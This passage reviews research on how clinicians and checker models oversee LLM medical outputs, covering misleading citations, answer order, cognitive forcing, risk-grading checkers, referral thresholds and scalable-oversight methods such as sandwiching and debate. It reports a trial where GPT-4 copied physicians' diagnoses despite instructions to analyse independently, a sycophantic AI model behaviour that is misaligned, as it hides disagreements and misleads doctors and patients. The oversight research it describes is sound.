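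The studies also used different kinds of explanation. In Spitzer's step-by-step format, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before its diagnosis, so a weak step could signal a wrong diagnosis. In Xu's study, GPT-4V only justified diagnoses that the researchers gave it. Teng's explanations were deliberately persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, so step-by-step reasoning is not fully reliable either.

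No experiment has yet given novices and specialists the same cases, explanation formats and errors, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the readers and how much from the explanations. Until one does, a tool for novices should probably avoid long arguments and point to findings they can check themselves, such as a blood result or part of the scan.

### What happened when CORA cited its sources

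A citation should make checking easier, because the reader can compare the answer with a published source instead of relying on memory. Many medical chatbots use "retrieval-augmented generation", in which software searches a library for relevant passages. The LLM then bases its answer on those passages and cites the ones it used.

Chanda and colleagues built such a system for skin disease, called CORA. For the questions in their experiment with physicians, it searched a major textbook and 72 European guidelines. The software finds 50 candidate passages, and a model checks whether they are enough to answer the question. If not, it rewrites the search, up to twice. The ten best passages then go to the model that writes the answer.

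Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and then decided whether to change their own. The researchers had not told them that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across the 736 decisions, they changed a wrong answer to the right one 110 times and a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. The detailed counts imply that CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it had given the same right answer as the physician, so the changes were presumably slips or second thoughts.

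The counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying its answers. But Chanda and colleagues wanted to know when the physicians would catch its errors.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
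| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more willing to change their answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's, whether CORA was right or wrong. They abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when none did. They were also too sceptical of correct answers without apparent support, and kept their own wrong answer in 33 of 50 such cases.

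The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. Three physicians rated CORA's citations for 192 questions. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of them found the citations supportive, and on 66% of the others. But most of its answers were in the first group, so by these percentages that group still included 11 of its 24 wrong answers. A physician who accepted every answer in that group would have missed nearly half of the errors.

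### A source on the right subject

A cited passage can be accurate and relevant without showing that the chatbot's answer is right. Suppose a chatbot recommends doxycycline, an antibiotic, for a pregnant woman with severe acne, and cites a guideline passage stating that doxycycline works for acne. The passage is true, but it doesn't mention that doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy. A reader needs much the same knowledge to notice that omission as to catch the error without a citation.

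Chanda and colleagues think a citation that seems to support a wrong answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable. That is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. They relied on the physicians' own ratings of whether citations were supportive, rather than randomly assigning supportive and unsupportive ones. A physician whom CORA had partly convinced may have been more likely to rate a passage as supportive. The questions on which a wrong answer seemed well supported may also have been harder. And since every physician saw citations, no comparison group saw the same wrong answers without them.

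The sample is also small, with only 48 decisions in which the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the share of right answers that physicians kept is 17% to 53% when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and 79% to 100% when none did. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true size of the difference is very uncertain.

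The citations could have been more or less persuasive in this setting than in a clinic. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, and a physician might trust a passage more if she knew it came from a guideline she recognized. But they also highlighted relevant sentences and made everyone rate each passage, while a busy doctor may not open the link. They chose the questions from the 45% for which the software classified the evidence it found as sufficient, so citations for other questions may be worse.

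The study doesn't show whether senior physicians are better than junior ones at seeing through a misleading citation. Accuracy rose at every level of experience, from residents to physicians with at least ten years of practice after residency, but the researchers did not report which physicians kept their right answers. With only 48 such decisions, they could hardly have compared the groups reliably.

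Other studies also suggest that citations make people trust answers. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted LLM answers more when they had citations, even randomly chosen ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model on 315 difficult cases, with and without tools such as web search. They preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases, although only 35% of its final answers were correct. A citation was the main reason for their preference in 45% of the cases where they chose that version.

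Yan and colleagues also report that physicians over-relied on 24% of the wrong answers from the version with tools. This figure is hard to interpret because the physicians had to rank answers from three models, and the researchers counted any wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance. If all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first, so a physician might have given first place to an answer she would never have used. The physicians did catch some misused sources. Of the 50 cases in which they rejected the reasoning of the version with tools, 15 involved evidence the model had misapplied.

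Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could warn readers when a search found little, and indicate whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Researchers could test whether this helps by randomly pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, contradict them or only match the topic, and by showing some answers without a citation.

Another option is to show the sources and leave out the answer. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) reports that a radiologist answered questions much more accurately with the passages a retrieval system found. The reader has to draw her own conclusion, so she can't copy a wrong answer, although the passages can still mislead her. This result comes from a single radiologist, so it only justifies running a larger trial.

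### Who should answer first

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement first, so that the model's answer can't influence it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, an article on Xu's study, likewise reports that requiring users to commit to an initial hypothesis may reduce over-reliance.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is a disadvantage when the AI is right, because a doctor who has already made up her mind may dismiss good advice as readily as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards.

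Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 39 residents and 31 attendings in the United States an hour to complete up to six vignettes. They randomly assigned 27 of these doctors to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. After the doctor's answer and the AI's analysis were both complete, the AI could produce a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

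Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it after answering on their own, up from 75% before they saw it. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and years of experience made no significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also took about a minute less per case, though that could be due to chance too.

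The trial doesn't show which order would help physicians reject a dangerous suggestion, or what would happen with a less accurate model. Its results seem to favour showing the AI's answer first, but the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so a physician who relied on it more would usually have done better. In 8% of cases, physicians who had answered first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI.

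### When the model copies the doctor

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. They examined a sample of 58 cases, half with the AI going first and half with it going second. When the AI went second, 48% of its diagnosis lists contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. When it went first, only 3% contained all three diagnoses given for the same vignette by a physician in the other group. The overlap in recommended next steps was 52% when the AI went second and 24% when it went first.

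The number of cases with overlapping diagnoses rose from one in 29 to 14 in 29. The sample covered only two of the six vignettes, so the rate could be quite different for other patients, but so large an increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The instruction probably failed because the physicians pasted the case and their own answers into the same message. An LLM bases each word it writes on all the text it has received, and telling it to ignore a diagnosis does not remove the diagnosis from that text. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can reward agreement. Everett and colleagues link the copying to this tendency to agree, known as "sycophancy".

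When a model copies a physician's diagnosis, it can hide a disagreement that would have prompted her to look again. Suppose a doctor misses the right diagnosis in 30 of 100 cases, and an independent model would disagree with her in 24 of them. If the model instead repeats her diagnosis in half of those 24, she gets only 12 warnings. In the other 12, she may become more confident because the model's answer seems to confirm hers. Nearly all the physicians in the trial said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their lists of diagnoses.

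The solution is to keep the doctor's and the model's opinions apart until both are complete. The doctor types her diagnosis into a form that the model can't read. The software sends only the case to the model, then displays both answers unchanged, side by side. Any comparison by a model should wait until the software has saved the first analysis. A doctor using an ordinary chatbot can do something similar by writing her diagnosis on paper and pasting only the case into a new chat.

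Her opinion can still reach the model through her description of the patient. If she suspects a chest infection, she may describe the cough in detail and leave out the swollen calf, and the model will probably suggest an infection too. In the trial, everyone pasted in the same complete vignette, so this problem did not arise. In a hospital, software could reduce it by sending the model the original test results and the patient's own account instead of the doctor's summary.

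### Making people stop and think

Having to answer first is an example of "cognitive forcing", a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Other examples include a checklist, a pause before a final diagnosis, and a requirement to name an alternative. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) discusses the idea in emergency medicine. It attributes most diagnostic errors there to faulty thinking, and proposes that doctors learn to monitor their own reasoning and interrupt it when a known bias might be at work.

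The idea did poorly when tested on novices. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught the method to 145 final-year medical students in Canada and compared them with 46 who had not had the lesson. Their trial, published in 2014 as *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, did not involve AI. The 90-minute seminar covered two biases: stopping the search after finding a single problem, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. About three weeks later, the students diagnosed test cases that could trigger these biases.

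On X-rays and heart tracings with two problems, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second one. On cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the right one. On cases with only one problem, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second problem that did not exist. The trained students reported a nonexistent second problem more often than they looked for a real one, so they had not learned to tell when a further search was worthwhile.

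Sherbino and colleagues offer several explanations. Forcing steps are meant to interrupt quick, intuitive judgements, but students may not have seen enough patients to make such judgements and may already be reasoning slowly. Asking them to think harder may overload them. The researchers suggest that experts might benefit more, because they rely more on intuition. A simpler possibility is that students who don't know the uncommon diagnosis won't find it by pausing.

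The trial does not rule out every useful effect. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, they did not assign students at random, and they taught only one session. They also taught a habit that students had to remember weeks later, whereas software can require the step every time.

Compulsory steps have worked better in some experiments with AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did. But people tended to find the most effective designs the most frustrating. A hospital that added such a step might well remove it after complaints, even if it was preventing errors.

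Forcing steps do not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such steps most. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to LLMs, cites work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

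CORA's results also suggest that forcing steps do not fully protect physicians from misleading citations. The physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, and had to assess every citation before changing their own. They still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, though they might have done even worse without those steps.

The software could ask the doctor to mark the sentence that applies to this patient's age, pregnancy or kidney function, which might work better than asking whether a passage supports the answer. In the doxycycline example, she would look for a sentence about pregnancy and find none. Marking sentences would take too long for every routine message, so a hospital could reserve it for decisions such as starting a high-risk drug or abandoning a diagnosis the doctor had already recorded.

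## Using a second model to check the first and refer doubtful cases

Reserving extra checks for risky decisions requires identifying those decisions first. A second model could do this by reading each draft before anyone acts on it, passing the drafts that look safe to a resident or student, and referring the rest to a specialist. Human sign-off alone leaves many errors for such a model to catch. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an AI system in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical record.

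### From draft to referral

Suppose an LLM condenses the findings of a chest X-ray into a short conclusion. A second model, the checker, compares this draft with the findings and looks for contradictions and omissions. It then grades the risk, and the grade determines who sees the draft next. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method of training such checkers that uses four risk grades defined by physicians.

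| Grade | Risk | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review is optional |
| 3 | Moderate | An expert must review it |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite it |

A novice could handle the first two grades, while the expert would get the other two along with the checker's list of suspected errors. Vedadi and colleagues instead had a physician sign off on every g-AMIE case.

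The risk grade matters as much as the list of errors. In one example from the MedVAL paper, the X-ray findings showed no sign of pneumonia, but the draft read "Suggestive of pneumonia". A physician graded the draft as high risk, while a model without MedVAL training graded it as low risk and flagged a different statement that was correct. Under the rules in the table, that draft could have gone out without expert review.

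### Training a checker without physicians' labels

Physicians' time is expensive, so Aali and colleagues trained their checkers on examples that a model had made and graded. GPT-4o first writes a normal output. It then writes another with deliberate errors of a chosen severity, scored 0 for none, 0.33 for low risk, 0.67 for moderate and 1 for high. In a separate step, GPT-4o grades both outputs on the same scale. The software keeps the pair for training only if the grades are close enough to the intended severities:

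agreement = 1 − [c² + (p − s)² + (p − c − s)²] ÷ 6

Here c is the grade for the normal output, p is the grade for the one with planted errors, and s is the intended severity. The first two terms penalise wrong grades, and the third penalises a wrong difference between the two grades. The checker is trained on pairs that score at least 0.9 and learns to give the same grades.

This filter is fairly loose. Suppose the instructions ask for a moderate-risk error, but GPT-4o grades the result as low risk and the normal output as free of risk. The agreement is still 0.96, so the filter keeps the pair, and the checker learns that an expert need not see such an output. GPT-4o's grade will sometimes be right, because models did not always plant errors as severe as instructed. But if GPT-4o has underestimated a real danger, the checker will learn to underestimate it too.

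To test the checkers, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, such as summarising X-ray reports, translating hospital records into Spanish and answering questions about medication. The researchers had again asked for outputs with errors of varying severity. In the table, "unsafe" means moderate or high risk, and d′ is calculated from the two percentages.

| Checker | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs passed | d′ |
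|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 8.6% | 96.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with MedVAL | 91.9% | 56.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 85.8% | 64.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with MedVAL | 83.9% | 75.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 83.5% | 86.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o with MedVAL | 79.2% | 90.6% | 2.1 |

The training helped the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, most. Before it, the model was about as bad at telling safe from unsafe as the Chinese trainees were at telling right answers from wrong ones. Afterward, it was much better than they were. This is useful for hospitals, which can run such small models on their own computers.

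GPT-4o gained little on this measure. It passed more safe outputs but also more unsafe ones. Aali and colleagues report an 8% improvement for GPT-4o in sorting outputs into all four grades, but a hospital deciding what to refer cares more about the line between grades 2 and 3.

On 90 outputs that several physicians had graded, GPT-4o matched the majority grade about as well as a single physician did. But the test had an unusual mix of errors. Fabricated claims made up 46% of the errors and missing claims only 14%, whereas Asgari and colleagues found far more omissions than hallucinations in clinical notes. In addition, more than half of the outputs were unsafe, so the test shows little about how a checker performs when errors are rare.

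### What a stricter threshold costs

If a checker produces a score instead of a verdict, the hospital can choose the threshold for referring an output to an expert. The hospital group described earlier has LLM tools that produce 10,000 outputs a day, 500 of them wrong. Suppose its checker has a d′ of 2, close to GPT-4o's, that the scores follow the bell curves assumed in calculating d′, and that an expert spends two minutes on each referral.

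| Wrong outputs referred | Right outputs referred | Referrals a day | Expert hours a day | Wrong outputs not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 466 | 16 | 250 |
| 80% | 12% | 1,572 | 52 | 100 |
| 95% | 36% | 3,907 | 130 | 25 |
| 99% | 63% | 6,459 | 215 | 5 |

Having experts read everything took 333 hours. Referring 80% of the errors takes less than a sixth of that, but each further increase adds more time than the last. Going from 95% to 99% adds 85 hours a day to catch 20 more errors. The hospital would probably want a strict threshold for drug doses and a lenient one for appointment letters.

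Experts still have to recognise the errors that reach them. If they catch 60%, as in the earlier example, they stop 240 errors a day at the 80% threshold, compared with 300 if they read everything. They may catch more than 60%, because one in four of the outputs they see is now wrong instead of one in 20.

The novice gets 8,428 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. If she performs like the Chinese trainees, she will catch about 26 errors and object to nearly 1,200 correct outputs. Reviewing all her objections would take the expert about 40 more hours. Setting the checker to refer 85% of errors instead of 80% would catch nearly as many errors and add only 15 hours. A second reading of the same text is therefore a poor use of a novice with so little ability to spot errors. She could help more by doing what the checker can't, such as asking the patient about allergies or confirming that someone examined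 the chest.

All these figures are based on the assumptions that the checker detects real errors about as well as planted ones and that its misses are unrelated to the novice's. A plausible error may well fool both, in which case the novice would catch fewer than 26.

### Two doctors and nine models read the same notes

In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) compared nine LLMs with two practising doctors at finding errors in clinical texts. Each of the 925 texts was either correct or contained one error planted by clinically trained people. Many of these errors were wrong conclusions. For example, one text describes a double beat at the tip of the heart, which points to abnormally thick heart muscle, but gives the diagnosis as a narrowed aortic valve. A checker can't catch this error by looking for a contradiction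 in a transcript.

The models did best when the software first showed them ten similar texts with the errors marked. GPT-5 was then right 74.1% of the time about whether a text contained an error, and GPT-4.1 72.9%. The doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%, but their results come from an earlier study and cover only some of the texts.

The two models had nearly the same accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. The reported rates imply that GPT-5 missed 24 of the 475 errors and flagged 216 of the 450 correct texts, while GPT-4.1 missed 156 errors and flagged 95 correct texts. As a first screen, GPT-5 would protect patients better, but it would send nearly half the correct texts to an expert. It also distinguished errors from correct texts better, with a d′ of about 1.7 compared with 1.2. By a rough calculation, the first doctor was about as good at this as GPT-5 and the second about as good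 as GPT-4.1. Both doctors were less extreme than GPT-5 in how readily they flagged texts.

Checking includes correcting errors as well as finding them. The best-performing models identified the faulty sentence slightly more often than the doctors did, but the second doctor's corrections scored higher than any model's. That score measures how closely a correction matches the reference wording, so a good correction that is worded differently scores lower. The first doctor's very low score may partly reflect a different writing style.

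The emergency doctors in Yesil's report missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in their discharge papers. The models also had trouble with abbreviations, especially without similar texts to learn from, so a second model may be a weak check on this error. Current models probably do better than those of 2025, but the remaining errors may also be harder to find.

### Eight identical wrong answers

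Some systems measure doubt by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. This can miss errors, because a model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it every time. If eight answers were independent and each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight were wrong would be less than three in a million, but repeated answers from the same model are not independent.

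*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model's answers agree but are wrong. The system drew eight answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed immediately on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the error rate was much higher on MedQA questions that needed several rounds of discussion. But it can't distinguish the 100 wrong unanimous answers from the 646 right ones.

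Wang and colleagues therefore look for other signs of error in unanimous answers, starting with the reasons given. Another model extracts the concluding claim from each of the eight explanations and estimates how strongly the claims in each pair support each other. Answers that rest on real knowledge should have compatible reasons, while a shared mistake may be justified differently each time.

The system also challenges the answer by searching for documents that favour other answers, showing them to the model and asking the question eight more times. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original unanimous answer was wrong, and in only 3.3% to 5.5% where it was right. About three-quarters or more of the wrong answers therefore did not change. The changes depended on the documents, because telling the model to play devil's advocate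 without them changed none of the 746 answers.

The system combines the two tests into a score and leaves the question to a clinician if the score is too low. To set the threshold, a hospital chooses the highest error rate it will accept and tries the system on questions with known answers. Suppose the limit is 15%, and at one threshold the system answers 200 test questions and gets 25 wrong. That is 12.5%, but a system with a true error rate of 15% would do at least that well nearly one time in five, so the threshold fails. If it gets only 15 wrong, that chance falls to about one in a thousand and the threshold passes. The actual procedure sets a stricter bar when it tries many thresholds, since one might pass by luck. It then uses the passing threshold at which the system answers the most questions.

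The error rate among the answered questions will stay within the limit with a probability that the hospital chooses in advance, such as 95%. This guarantee holds even with a poor score, which only makes the system abstain more often.

The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the test questions, so a hospital would have to repeat the calibration when its patients or its use of the system changed. It also applies only on average across questions, not to any one patient, and fatal errors count the same as trivial ones.

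With a 15% limit, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, or about a third of all MedQA questions, and got 9.0% of those answers wrong. This is better than 13.4%, but still far too high for unsupervised medical advice. With more test questions and a 10% limit, it could answer only 22% of the unanimous questions. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but Wang and colleagues tested only three small models on multiple-choice questions. They also agree that researchers still need to find out whether clinicians can use the evidence the system sends with its referrals.

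### What happens after someone says no

Flagged outputs need to be corrected as well as rejected, especially when an AI system makes a series of decisions about the same patient. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases from two hospitals' records and a set of teaching cases. At each stage, seven AI systems chose tests, treatment and next steps using only the information available at that point. Physicians and other people with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of the decisions.

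A checker that reads only the final diagnosis would miss unsafe decisions made earlier in the case. Among cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55% of those from a Chinese hospital, 76% of those from an American hospital and 40% of the teaching cases included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the stronger systems, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of the Chinese cases, but 35% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was missing an urgent action.

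The researchers then went back to 150 first errors and let the same system continue from each one with different feedback. In one version of the feedback, the system was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. Another version gave the problem, the right action and the reason.

| | Rejection only | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
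| Next decision also defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A student who senses that something is wrong but can't identify it can give only nonspecific feedback, which left about three-quarters of the errors in place. An expert can tell the AI what the error is. For a novice, referring a doubtful plan to an expert is therefore more useful than asking the AI to try again.

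New problems followed even good corrections more often than they followed bare rejections (a difference of 10.5 points, 95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). The raters found few corrections that were dangerous in themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying a correction after the facts had changed. For example, an expert might tell the system to withhold a blood thinner until a scan rules out bleeding. If the scan is clear the next day, continuing to withhold the drug is a new error. The researchers prepared the corrections in advance, so no human overseer could update them. A real expert who stayed with the case might prevent some of these problems, but doing so would take more of her time.

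### Non-experts who supervise a stronger model

AI safety researchers have long worked on a more general version of this problem, called scalable oversight, in which people must supervise a model on tasks they could not judge well unaided. The main proposal in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) became known as "sandwiching", because the model knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, and the experts then judge how close the non-experts came to matching expert supervision. Medical advice was one of the original examples, because even GPT-3 probably knew more medicine than a layperson.

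In an early experiment of this kind, Bowman and colleagues (2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than the people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people could work out when a model was wrong by questioning it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit could have come from people answering when they knew and otherwise copying the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model does not, so the benefit shrinks as models improve. In two new experiments, Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage from simple aids. Reading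 arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong, but people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. For the pregnant woman with acne, one model might defend doxycycline and the other would presumably point out the risk to the pregnancy. The student, as judge, would only need to recognise a good objection, not think of the risk herself.

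Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and questions about science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Among those who judged a debate individually, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41% to 58%. Hearing a single model argue for one side produced no gain. When the researchers combined several people's judgements, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to 65%. Debate helped, but guessing would give 50%, so a student who is right 58% of the time is still far from matching an expert.

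Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered a small model's, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. Panels of identical models also did worse when they had to reach a consensus. Members in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, which is another reason to be wary of agreement.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.

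### When a person should get the doubtful cases

Of these experiments, one from Google DeepMind is the most like a referral system. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking model and tested it on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. The model searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, paid online raters checked the sentence instead.

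The model alone was 87.7% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the raters were 71.3% accurate and the model 60.5%. Using the raters for those sentences and the model for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The raters did better still when they saw the web pages and quotations that the model had found, but not its verdict. Their majority vote on the doubtful sentences was then 84.5% accurate, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing the model's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing arguments, much like a short debate, made no clear difference.

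These benefits depended on the raters' skill. With practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75% to 83%. The web evidence then no longer helped, and seeing the model's verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A hospital might therefore need to change what its checker displays as residents gain experience.

The confidence threshold also missed many errors. The reported percentages imply that about 125 of the model's 236 wrong ratings were on sentences it was confident about, so no person saw them. Even if the human raters had made no mistakes, the total would have risen to only 93.5%.

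Referral helped because the raters were more accurate than the model on its doubtful cases, but medical novices may not be. The Chinese trainees had the most trouble spotting errors in the clinical cases, where ChatGPT-4o also did badly. If a checker's result is uncertain because a case is difficult, a student will probably be unsure too, and the case should go to a specialist. Confirming a fact on a web page is also much easier than deciding which treatment suits a patient with three diseases.

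None of these oversight experiments used medical students or junior doctors as the non-experts. A medical version of sandwiching could give trainees the same outputs, with a realistic error rate, both with and without a checker, and compare their decisions with specialists'. It should also include a group that always follows the checker. If trainees with the checker do no better than that group, they add nothing to the checker's verdicts, even if they do better than trainees working alone.

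### Who checks the checker

Automatic judges are fast and often agree well with clinicians. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of their use in healthcare, describes one that graded summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. But how well they agree depends on what they are judging. In another study it covers, five models judged answers to patients' questions. On average they were 98% accurate about whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% accurate about whether it left something out and 70% accurate about how much harm it might do. The low accuracy on omissions matters for patients because omissions made up most of the severe errors found by Wu and colleagues.

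The model that scored decisions for Chen and colleagues was too strict. It rated 50% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings. A hospital that relied on it would waste a lot of specialist time. The clinical standard was uncertain, though. When ten people with clinical backgrounds judged whether the same 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.16).

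A checker may also share the faults of the model it checks. Genovese and colleagues cite a GPT-4 judge that scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones, even when human readers preferred the human-written ones. Using a different company's model might help, and on general questions, panels of different models have matched human judgements better than one large model did. But in the study of patient summaries, a single model that reasoned step by step was more reliable than a panel.

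Someone therefore has to read some of the outputs that the checker passes. Experts who see only the referrals learn how often the checker raises false alarms but not how often it misses errors. With the 80% threshold in the earlier example, about 1.2% of the passed outputs are wrong. An expert who read 100 randomly chosen passed outputs a day would spend more than three hours on them and see about one error, so it could take weeks to notice that the checker was getting worse.

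Chen and colleagues used a more efficient method. They divided 1,289 AI case histories into groups by the judge's ratings and had clinicians review 300, taking more from the groups the judge rated unsafe. Each reviewed history represented a known number of others in its group, so the clinicians' ratings could correct the judge's false alarms and misses across the whole set.

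## Checking the system instead of every answer

A hospital that reads a sample of the outputs its automatic checker has passed will protect few patients directly, but it will learn how often the checker misses errors. It can also look for patterns of failure across all its LLM tools and fix their causes. Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals track the abilities that many tools share, and Amoei and colleagues propose that they count how often a model and a clinician are wrong about the same patient. Both proposals are still largely theoretical.

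### Why watching each tool separately falls short

Hospitals learned how to monitor AI from models built for one job, such as predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Developers train such a model on records from particular hospitals and years. As patients and treatments change, new cases look less like the training records and the model's predictions get worse. Kellogg and colleagues regard this decline as a given, so it made sense to monitor how well each model performed its own task.

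Developers train an LLM on a huge general collection of text, so it has no original patient population to drift away from. The hospital usually doesn't know what that text included. The model's performance can still change when medical knowledge advances, someone rewords a prompt, or the vendor alters the model without telling anyone. Such a change may affect every tool that uses the model.

In the earlier example of an LLM losing information from very long records, staff noticed the pattern only after pooling reports from three tools. To see why pooling helps, suppose reviewers read 200 clinic notes, 200 discharge instructions and 200 summaries of hospital stays each month, and normally find missing information in 1% of each. One month they find four faulty documents of each kind instead of the expected two. A single tool would produce four or more by chance about one month in seven, so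 reviewers who saw only the notes would have little reason to worry. But 12 or more faulty documents among all 600 would occur by chance only about one month in 50.

Pooling can also make a fault in one tool harder to see. If only the discharge instructions had got worse, reviewers might have found eight faulty sets of instructions and two faulty outputs from each of the other tools. The total would again be 12, but eight from one tool is a far stronger warning, because it would happen by chance in only about one month in a thousand. A hospital therefore needs to check both the total and the count for each tool.

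### What to track, and who acts on it

The preliminary list by Kellogg and colleagues has ten abilities. Five involve transforming text: summarising, extracting facts, assigning codes, simplifying and translating. The others are clinical reasoning, finding relevant documents, and controls such as detecting fabricated content and refusing unsafe requests. One tool may depend on several abilities. Writing discharge instructions, for example, requires both summarising and simplifying.

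For each ability, the hospital would measure the model's accuracy, its stability when the prompt or the quality of the data changes, and differences in its performance between groups of patients. The hospital would also track how much users edit the output. For clinical reasoning, it would check whether the model agrees with users too readily.

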